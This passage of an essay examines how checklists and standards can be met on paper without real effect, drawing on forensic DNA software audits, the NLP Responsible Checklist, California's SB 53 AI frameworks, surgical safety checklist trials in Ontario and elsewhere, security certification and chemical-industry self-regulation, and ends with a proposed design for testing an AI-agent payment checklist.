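| Choosing what to audit | A test of the software together with the analyst who uses it, on samples like those in real cases | Two audits gave the software the true number of people in each mixture, which an analyst would have to estimate |
| Setting expectations | Performance requirements fixed in advance | Words such as "high", "close" and "intuitive", often with no stated threshold |
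| Measuring performance | Repeated tests on many types of sample | Accuracy tests only on DNA from one person, the easiest kind |
| Judging the results | Limits on when the laboratory may use the software | No limits by type of sample, and errors described as "not unexpected" |
| Reporting | Enough detail for an outsider to check the work | Samples described only as "varying" in important respects |

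The first stage matters because analysts can misjudge how many people contributed to a mixture. In New York's later audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then wrongly excluded some of the contributors. An audit can avoid this problem by supplying the true number, but a laboratory working on a real case doesn't know it. The same New York report said that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain odd results, but nobody had tested whether analysts do.

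In Maryland's audit, up to 1.3% of the software's results for non-contributors were false positives, and up to 16% of its results for true contributors were false negatives. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected" without first specifying the expected error rates. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor might well disagree about whether those rates are acceptable, but none of the five reports mentioned what the people relying on the results would need.

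New York's later audit did set a limit, under which the laboratory would report any likelihood ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This is a sensible protection against weak results, but it doesn't stop the laboratory from using the software on samples likely to produce a large error. If the software wrongly gives an innocent person a ratio of 50,000, the result still goes to court.

### How the wording allowed it

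Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to how the standard is written, which leaves some key terms undefined. The standard describes validation as a way to find the system's "limitations", and the factsheet explains that these mark out the range of DNA profiles on which the program works. But the standard doesn't define the word or require a laboratory to list any limitations, and assessors would judge compliance against the standard alone.

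The standard also uses weak verbs, requiring laboratories to "address" accuracy and precision and "consider" the effect of miscounting the people in a sample. Palm Beach addressed precision, the consistency of results across repeated runs, by suggesting that its tests of an earlier version and other experiments were enough. Tests must be "sufficient", but the standard gives no minimum and doesn't require laboratories to set one. Maryland tested precision on a single four-person sample, while New York's later audit used eight samples with two to five people each.

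The requirements also assess the software's accuracy and error rates separately from the choices analysts make, although the two need to be tested together. A laboratory can meet the first requirement by measuring errors with the true number of people, and the second by changing that number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It would then pass both without finding out how often the software is wrong when analysts choose the number, which is what a court needs to know.

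These faults matter because judges pay attention to compliance. Before a trial, an American court may hold a hearing on whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to put before a jury. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including those of the Academy's standards board, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. This is close to what Edelman described in employment law. A judge who has no time to read the audit can ask whether it met a standard, and may take the answer as a finding about quality.

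Judges have also used the limits that audits set. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, they excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. If an audit sets no range, the defence will find it much harder to challenge a result on that ground.

Those two cases also show that some laboratories establish limits, so the five reports may not be typical. About 90 American laboratories use STRmix, and most have not published their audits. Three of the five reports predated the standard, and only Maryland's said that it complied. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. Two members of the team often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, so they have useful experience but also a professional interest in the dispute. The study doesn't show that any laboratory produced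 a wrong result in a real case.

The permissive reading is fair for the question being asked, though, because it shows the least a laboratory could do and still have a case for claiming compliance. Audits finished before 2020 could also pass without changes, and the gaps at each stage make it hard to believe that the laboratories were already doing everything the standard's writers wanted. If good and poor audits can both comply, compliance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a good audit, and a judge should give it very little weight.

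### Checklists from 3,214 research papers

ASB 018 was too easy to satisfy. The Responsible NLP Checklist, which natural language processing researchers complete when they submit a paper, has a different weakness, because they can fill it in carelessly and still have their paper accepted. EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, published the checklists for the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers.

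The checklist has 23 questions. Five are general, such as whether the authors used human annotators. The other 18 ask for details, such as whether an ethics board approved the work. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They should name a section of the paper for each "yes" and give an explanation for each "no", but "not applicable" needs neither.

Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 explanations for "no" answers in the conference's main track and used word counts to judge 44.9% of them poor or in bad faith. They labelled explanations of more than ten words "adequate" and counted the rest as failures. Of these, 721 were "brief", with ten words or fewer, and 213 were empty.

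A short explanation can be good. Jinnath and Zhao's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of how to explain a "no", but their method would count it as a failure because it has only eight words. A long explanation can also be useless. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word counts are a crude measure and recommend that people read the explanations in future work. Until somebody does, the safest figure for clear failures is the 213 empty explanations, or about 10%.

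The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. Some authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a detailed question that depended on it. For example, they might say they had not used or created any data, code or models, then say they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao report in their abstract that 6% of checklists had such a contradiction, but the figures in their results are much higher: 281 of 1,809 papers (15.5%) in the main track and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's second track. Errors in reading the forms are unlikely to explain the contradictions, since a manual check of 2,911 entries found only three mistakes. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but it may be the general one. A wrong tick on a form also doesn't mean that the research was careless.

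Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, but "dismissed" seems too strong. The question was whether the authors had discussed any risks in the paper. Authors seem to have answered "no" for only 223 main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". That answer may be reasonable for a paper on, say, the grammar of a dead language. It is also the easiest answer for an author in a hurry, because it needs no explanation, and the checklist doesn't show which authors chose it for that reason.

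The larger gap in the study is that Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how many "yes" answers were false. "Yes" answers made up 58% of those in the main track. A false "yes" produces a false pass, whereas an author who answers "no" and explains it badly has at least admitted that something is missing. Jinnath and Zhao found some authors who answered "yes" on risks but pointed to a section that discussed only technical limitations. They have linked the answers to the text of the cited sections, so somebody could now check a random sample.

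They also found that authors often cited the same section for several questions. In one case, more than 40 references pointed to fewer than five sections. This makes a reviewer's job harder, but it doesn't necessarily show laziness, because one methods section could properly answer several questions about an experiment.

Two of their proposed remedies would probably make the forms look better without making authors more careful. One is a minimum word count, which authors could meet by padding. The other is to disable the detailed questions when someone answers "no" to the general one. This would prevent contradictions, but it would remove one of the few signs of carelessness that readers can see. Checking a few "yes" answers in each paper would be more work, but it would give authors a reason to make sure those answers were true.

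### When companies write their own rules

The employers Edelman studied influenced the meaning of a law indirectly, over many years. Some AI laws give companies this influence from the start. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover listed topics, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors, but the developer decides most of what to promise on each. Breaking the framework can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

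Checking a company against its own commitments gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer writes "we will pause training if a model passes this threshold" and another writes "we may consider additional measures, including a pause". If both have models that pass the threshold and both continue training, only the first has broken its framework, even though the second's safety practices may be the same or worse.

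Companies also have reasons to promise more. Customers, employees and journalists read the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish the change and justify it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer risks breaking it by describing safeguards it doesn't have. A public promise is worth more when a state can enforce it, even if companies then make fewer promises.

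It is unclear how much the law has affected the wording. SaferAI found a lot of discretionary language in the frameworks it scored, but much of it is older than the law. xAI weakened its promise of outside testing the month before California's governor signed the bill. After the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it gave reasons other than the law. Companies could have been anticipating the law, responding to competition or correcting promises they now saw as mistakes.

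A better test would measure how often the same companies wrote "will" and "may" before and after the law, and compare the change with that at developers too small to have these duties. Regulators could also reduce the incentive by setting a minimum standard for the most important promises. For example, a developer could still choose its own threshold for dangerous capabilities, but would have to state it as a number or a test result that an outsider could check.

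### Can empty compliance become real?

A defender of these structures could argue that even a symbolic one is a start. A company that appoints an ethics officer for appearances has still hired somebody whose job is ethics. That person may find allies, ask for a budget and point to the company's own policy when a manager resists. Edelman accepted that symbolic structures could lead to real change in this way.

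Deng and colleagues' review gives this some support. In studies from before 2022, tests for unfair bias mostly depended on individual enthusiasts, and some practitioners found problems by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular procedures, specialist staff and testing early in a project. Developers had rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but some teams now have them in their ordinary tools and have adapted the items themselves. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, although this also gives them a reason to produce documents for their own sake.

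The evidence is mainly about what people say they do. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments. The earlier and later studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. In one exception, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 were interviewed again in 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. That is a change in attitudes, but none of this evidence shows whether AI systems cause less harm.

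The start-up workshop suggests that a requirement can gain substance when it meets a need the team already has. The team wanted a tool for tracing faults, realised that it would also meet the Act's logging requirement, and installed it. One participant said afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't know whether the change in attitude will last. The workshop also did little for the documents that seemed to serve only auditors. Those may be the most important ones when a company's interests differ from the public's, because outsiders can't rely on the company to look for problems it would prefer not to find.

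Waiting for a structure to become useful is also risky if people rely on it in the meantime. An ethics office that does nothing for its first five years does little direct harm if everyone knows it does nothing, but if a court or regulator treats the office as evidence of safety, the company has less reason to improve it.

Better wording in a standard can make empty compliance harder. Jin and colleagues advise people who write standards to work out the least somebody could do to meet each requirement, and to state who must do the work, what the minimum is and which earlier steps it depends on. For example, ASB 018 requires test samples that represent a laboratory's real cases, but doesn't require the laboratory to write down what those cases are like. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the samples are representative.

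The requirement to "consider" the number of people in a mixture could become much stronger:

- The laboratory's own analysts estimate the number for every test sample, without knowing the answer.
- The laboratory reports the error rates that result, separately for mixtures of two, three, four and five people.
- Before the test, it states the highest error rates it will accept.
- It does not use the software on any kind of mixture that exceeds those rates.

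Laboratories would still choose their own limits, but they would have to state them before seeing the results. This addresses the usual objection that specific rules prevent experts from using their judgement. Compliance would cost more, and some laboratories would have to stop analysing certain samples, which is probably one reason vague standards are popular with the organisations that have to follow them. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest involving other people in writing the standards, including defence lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

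### ECAISA, a checklist designed to resist gaming

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tries to build protection against empty compliance into a checklist from the start. The checklist, called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), is for research papers that make claims about AI safety. It is meant to make the evidence for those claims easier for others to check and challenge, and it doesn't certify that any system is safe.

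The code has eight principles:

1. Publish the methods, data and code, or explain what is missing and why.
2. Report everything, including failures and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
4. Have somebody independent verify the main claim.
5. Keep data and code available in stable, labelled versions.
6. Have people try to break the result.
7. Keep a structured record of what is uncertain.
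8. State what the claim means for decisions, and what it doesn't.

An assessor gives each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper meets the threshold. If in doubt, the assessor gives the lower mark. The full set of duties applies only to claims that people will use to justify releasing or regulating a system, and exploratory work has a much lighter burden.

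Navaie tried the scale on eight well-known papers and reports a kappa of 0.79, which is usually considered substantial agreement. But one author did most of the scoring, and a second person scored only three of the papers, so the kappa was calculated from just 24 marks, of which the two assessors agreed on 20. Navaie says the margin of error is wide and the result shows only that a second person can use the scale. Both assessors were part of the project, so outsiders might agree less.

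The scores need careful interpretation. All eight papers got 0 for full reporting and 0 for recording uncertainty, so neither principle separated better papers from worse ones. Navaie writes in the discussion that independent verification was also near zero in every group of papers, but the accompanying table gives averages of 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of duties, where it includes appointing a devil's advocate and labelling speculation, but "decision relevance" in the scoring scale. An assessor could reasonably give different marks depending on which version they read.

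In a separate pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices and found that nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. None of the eight papers in the first trial got even a partial mark for recording uncertainty, because that item requires structured records, such as a list of assumptions and possible failures. The two samples were different, but the same research could probably score very well or very badly on handling uncertainty, depending on how strict the item is. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent check of its main claim, but with only ten papers and one assessor, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%.

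Navaie adds seven mechanisms to make hollow compliance more difficult. Each would help, but each leaves a gap:

| Mechanism | What could still get through |
|---|---|
| Random checks of published code and data | Poor research that matches its description |
| A lottery to choose claims for independent verification | Claims that the authors have put in a less demanding category |
| Digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files | Files that were useless from the start |
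| A public channel for reporting errors | Errors in work that no outsider examines |
| A public log of what the authors withheld and why | A plausible reason that outsiders can't check |
| Minimum contents for reports of attempts to break a result | A weak attempt, fully described |
| Disclosure of any special access the authors had | Results that outsiders still can't reproduce |

The most serious gap is in the lottery, which picks claims at random for verification. Navaie says that random selection stops a laboratory from avoiding verification by presenting its strongest claims as less important. But the lottery covers only the two most demanding categories of claim, so a laboratory can avoid it by putting its claim in a lower category. To close this gap, someone other than the laboratory would need to decide the category, or the lottery would have to include some claims from every category.

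Random checks work as a deterrent only if the penalty is large enough. Faking the work stops being profitable when

chance of a check × chance that the check finds the problem × penalty > money saved by faking

Suppose a proper replication package costs £20,000 to prepare and a hollow one costs £2,000, so faking saves £18,000. If organisers check 5% of papers and each check has a 50% chance of detecting a hollow package, the penalty deters faking only if it is worse for the authors than losing £720,000. If they check 20% and the chance of detection is 90%, it only has to be worse than losing £100,000. Withdrawing a paper might be that bad for a young researcher, but probably not for a large company. Better checks are therefore as important as more frequent ones.

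This calculation applies to people who know they are faking. A team that fills in its uncertainty record because the form requires it, and believes it has done enough, won't weigh the chance of a penalty. A random check could still show such a team what is missing, provided the rules make clear what counts as enough. Some of ECAISA's thresholds have the same weakness as ASB 018. To meet the first principle, for example, authors must release "sufficient" material to allow "meaningful scrutiny". The item on breaking a result is better because it requires a stated threat, a systematic test and a report of both successes and failures.

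Nobody has tested whether any of the seven mechanisms reduces empty compliance, or whether papers with higher scores are more reliable. Navaie proposes to test this in four stages. The first two would measure agreement between more assessors on more papers. The third would compare similar papers with and without the recommended practices, to see whether results from papers that use them replicate better. In the fourth, a conference, funder or laboratory would require one group of projects to follow the code and compare them with a control group. That comparison would be much more informative than another measure of agreement between assessors, especially if the people judging the research didn't know which projects had followed the code.

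## Does making a checklist compulsory reduce harm?

Researchers have compared results with and without a checklist in surgery, where harm is fairly easy to define and hospitals keep records of it. A surgical checklist seemed to save many lives when eight hospitals piloted it, but had little measurable effect when Ontario, Canada, made it compulsory.

### The eight-hospital study

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items remind the team to do routine tasks, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before surgery and counting the sponges afterwards. Others prompt the team to share information, with everyone giving their name and role and the surgeon describing any difficult steps and how much blood the patient might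 lose.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and another 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, though the change was statistically significant at only three.

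The hospitals got much more than a checklist. Each had a local leader and management support, and the researchers told it where its care was weak before introducing the checklist. Staff received training, and the research team visited every site. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics, because patients due to get them on the ward often got them late. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which could explain much of the drop in infections.

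The cause of the rest is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as checking the patient's airway. At one hospital, staff carried out all six for about 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team discussions, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed, and the study had no comparison hospitals that could have revealed it.

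### Ontario's compulsory checklist

Ontario's health ministry required a checklist in every operating room, and from July 2010 hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the results at 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with another beginning three months after. The earlier periods included 109,341 operations in total, and the later ones 106,370.

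O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, made a similar comparison for children at 116 hospitals. They compared a full year before the checklist with a full year after it, with about 14,400 operations in each.

| Outcome within 30 days | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, all patients | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
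| Complications, all patients | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) | 0.97 (0.90–1.03) |
| Complications or death, children | 4.08% (3.76–4.40) | 4.12% (3.80–4.45) | 1.01 (0.90–1.14) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome became less common, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. None of these changes was statistically significant, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and at least 98% after that.

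A few of the more specific outcomes did change. Unplanned repeat operations fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, but blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07%, and the odds of a complication after day surgery more than doubled. A checklist is unlikely to have caused these increases, which more likely reflect chance or changes in record-keeping. Either could also make a useless checklist look effective in a before-and-after study.

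### Was the early result too good?

Urbach told Global News that the checklist may have been "oversold". The early studies could have exaggerated its effect in several ways. Staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully, and a hospital is more likely to publish its results if deaths fall after it introduces the checklist than if nothing changes.

Atul Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don’t*, replied that the Ontario study was too small. He had led the team that developed the checklist, so he was not neutral, but he had a point. If the fall in deaths from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, the checklist prevented about 60 deaths per 100,000 operations. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 294,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

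The Ontario study was still large enough to almost certainly rule out a halving of deaths like the 2009 result. Its confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the compulsory checklist could have had a worthwhile benefit. Gawande cites a programme at 74 US veterans' hospitals that reduced deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals, and an effect of that size is just inside Ontario's range.

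Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, but this doesn't seem to explain the adult results. About 61% had day surgery, compared with fewer than 10% in the 2009 study, and O'Leary and colleagues suggest that a checklist may prevent little when serious complications are already rare. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%. That relative fall was about the same as for all patients, and it was also not statistically significant.

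A randomised trial gives better evidence of what the checklist can do. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues randomised the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using it. A new specialty started every three to four weeks, so for much of the trial some were using the checklist while others were still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

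The 11.5% excludes 820 operations in which staff did not complete the checklist, 27% of those performed after its introduction. Including them gives 12.4%, still a large improvement. The mix of patients also changed, with bone and joint surgery rising from 33% of operations to 55%. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found about twice the odds of a complication without the checklist, but this analysis also excluded the 820 operations. Five specialties is also a small number for a randomised comparison.

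*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes one other randomised trial, with 700 patients at an Indian hospital. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common with the checklist, but the overall complication rate did not differ. The surgical teams knew which patients were in the checklist group, which may have affected how they treated the others.

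The two trials make it likely that the checklist can prevent some complications. The 2009 figures are probably still too high for an ordinary hospital, especially for deaths.

### Ticked, but not carried out

The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial that Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, wrote to accompany the Ontario study. Leape thought the checklist probably failed because staff did not really use it. When a checklist is compulsory, he wrote, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked".

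Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance figures. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, usually decided whether the team had completed the list. Self-reported figures can be far too high. MDedge's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* cites a British study in which observers found that teams complied with the checks before surgery in 55% of operations and the checks after surgery in only 9%.

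Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 operating-room staff across Canada in 2011, including 17 in Ontario. Most said teams went through the checklist incompletely or inconsistently, and several said colleagues marked it complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Others described surgeons who refused to take part and colleagues who rolled their eyes.

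Hospitals had also rewritten the list to fit their existing routines, sometimes removing the conversations it was supposed to start. Some small hospitals, for example, dropped the introductions. This is closer to symbolic compliance than to gaming, since a hospital could honestly report that it had used its checklist. The interviews can't show how common this was, because only about 6% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more eager to talk.

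Poor use probably explains only part of Ontario's weaker result. In the 2009 study, results improved even though staff carried out all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients with the checklist. Suppose a checklist reduces complications by 36% when a team uses it as well as the 2009 teams did, and has no effect when a team only ticks the boxes. At the most favourable end of Ontario's range, complications fell by about 10%, so teams would have used the checklist properly in at most 28% of operations. That is possible, but a combination of inconsistent use and a smaller true effect seems more likely.

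Comparing operations with completed and uncompleted lists can't show whether making a checklist compulsory reduces harm. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when the list was complete, but 57% higher when staff had not filled it in at all. Leaving the list blank is unlikely to have caused that increase. Staff probably skip the list more often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

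The claim that staff did not use the checklist also suits the checklist's supporters, who can make it about any disappointing result. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of surgical checklists. To test the claim, somebody has to watch what teams do. Gawande compares the Ontario study to a drug trial that never checked whether patients took the drug.

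The comparison is fair if the question is whether the checklist works. But a government deciding whether to make one compulsory needs to know the effect of the rule, which the Ontario study measures. If a rule leads people to tick boxes without doing the work, that is part of its effect.

### Did the researchers look too soon?

Gawande also objected that the Ontario researchers had measured results too soon. In the veterans' hospitals, deaths took three months to begin falling and then fell every quarter for a year. Scotland, which spent several years introducing the checklist with local champions and regular monitoring, also saw surgical deaths fall. But Global News reports that Scotland used checklists alongside other measures, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

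This explanation is the weakest. Haynes and colleagues began recording results in the first week of use and still found a large effect. Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. For children, there was still no improvement in the second year, which began more than a year after the ministry required the checklist. Some hospitals had adopted the checklist before or during the first year, which would have hidden part of any benefit but probably would not have hidden a large one.

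Extra time would help most if hospitals used it for training. Leape told PSNet about a successful campaign against infections in Michigan hospitals, which is often credited to a simple checklist. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter of commitment, and staff spent five months on training and data collection before the campaign began. The veterans' hospitals also combined the checklist with a day of team training. These programmes are good evidence that the whole package works, but not of how much the checklist contributes, because the training might have worked without it.

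### Security certificates

Governments also require checks on the security products they buy. They can't inspect the inside of every firewall or router, so many ask for a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The vendor describes what the product's security features do, an accredited laboratory tests those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Products for US national security systems generally need such a certificate.

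Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, sorts the things that go wrong into nine classes:

| Failure class | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The features customers rely on most are outside the part of the product that the laboratory tests |
| Required features | The rules for this type of product require it to store its own logs, and it can't |
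| Claims and behaviour | The vendor claims twelve encryption options, but the product offers nine |
| Evidence | The record shows that the product refused a connection, but not that it did so for the right reason |
| Cryptography | The certificate for an encryption algorithm covers a different processor |
| Test coverage | The laboratory tests the product thoroughly when it receives connections, but not when it starts them |
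| Vulnerability analysis | The evaluator looks mainly for publicly known flaws that an attacker with basic skills could use |
| Instructions | The manual doesn't lead users to the settings that the laboratory tested |
| Later changes | A security update turns the product into an uncertified version |

Some of these failures mainly cause delay. If an evaluator finds that a product lacks three of the twelve encryption options the vendor claims, the vendor has to correct the claim or the product. Narrow scope, thin testing and unusable instructions are more dangerous because the product can still get its certificate.

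A compulsory certificate can even become harmful when a vendor releases a security update. The user may have to choose between installing the update and keeping the certified version, which has a known weakness. Certificates can be extended to minor updates, but Patel says this procedure is slower than attackers are.

Researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels. In one case, they defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Certified products can therefore be insecure, but uncertified ones might be worse. Patel doesn't say how common the failures are and refers readers to sec-certs, a project that matches published vulnerabilities to certified products.

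Even a complete count of those vulnerabilities would not show what certification achieves without a comparison with similar uncertified products. The count also depends on how hard people have looked for them, and they may look harder at products that governments use.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a comparison between members and non-members of a safety programme called Responsible Care. Canada's chemical trade association started the programme in 1985, the year after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the main American association adopted it in 1988. The American association required its members to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, but members that did little faced no serious penalty.

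Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that plants reported to the US government. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

Membership in Responsible Care was therefore not a sign of faster improvement. The programme may not have caused members' slower progress, though, because companies chose whether to join the association, and members may have differed from non-members in other ways. The result is a good reason to doubt codes that nobody enforces, but a much weaker reason to doubt programmes with outside inspections and penalties.

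### Designing a study of AI checklists

A study of an AI checklist would need a definition of harm that does not depend on the checklist. Suppose 40 companies use AI agents to pay their suppliers, and the checklist covers the conditions for stopping a wrong payment. The study could define harm as a payment to the wrong account that the company has not recovered after 30 days, and use bank records to count these payments. Staff reports would be a poor substitute because a good checklist may make people notice and report more errors, which would make the companies that use it look less safe.

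The harm also has to be common enough to measure. If 10 in every 100,000 payments are lost and the checklist halves that number, a study would need about 470,000 payments with the checklist and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large companies could run a study of that size, but no study could measure a checklist's effect on a catastrophe that might happen once in decades.

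For rare harms, researchers could instead measure how many planted errors the staff catch. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80% takes only about 80 planted errors in each group, but researchers would have to assume that catching planted errors prevents real losses. Both calculations treat every payment as independent. Payments within one company share the same staff and software, so a real study would need a larger sample.

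The researchers could then draw lots for the order in which companies adopt the checklist, as in the Norwegian trial, with five companies starting every three months. Each month, they would compare companies that had started with those still waiting. This comparison is especially important for AI because a supplier may replace the model halfway through the study. If researchers only compared results before and after adoption, they would mistake the new model's effects for the checklist's. In a staggered study, the new model could reach both groups at about the same time.

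The analysis should count all of a company's payments from its start date onward, including those made when staff ignored the checklist. Leaving those out would repeat the problem with the 820 Norwegian operations. The study should also continue for at least a year after the last company starts, since the benefits may take time to appear and staff may gradually become less attentive.

Someone other than the people who fill in the checklist also has to find out whether staff follow it. Observers could run unannounced drills and use system logs to check whether the stop command worked. The people counting the losses should not know which companies have started using the checklist.

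Testing the effect of compulsion itself would take a further comparison. One group of companies could receive the same checklist and training, and a randomly chosen half of them would have to publish their results. Another group could receive the training without the checklist, to show whether the checklist adds anything. This would require more companies, but it would separate the effects that the surgical studies could not. If the companies that must publish report better compliance but lose just as much money as the half that need not, the requirement has improved their records without reducing their losses.
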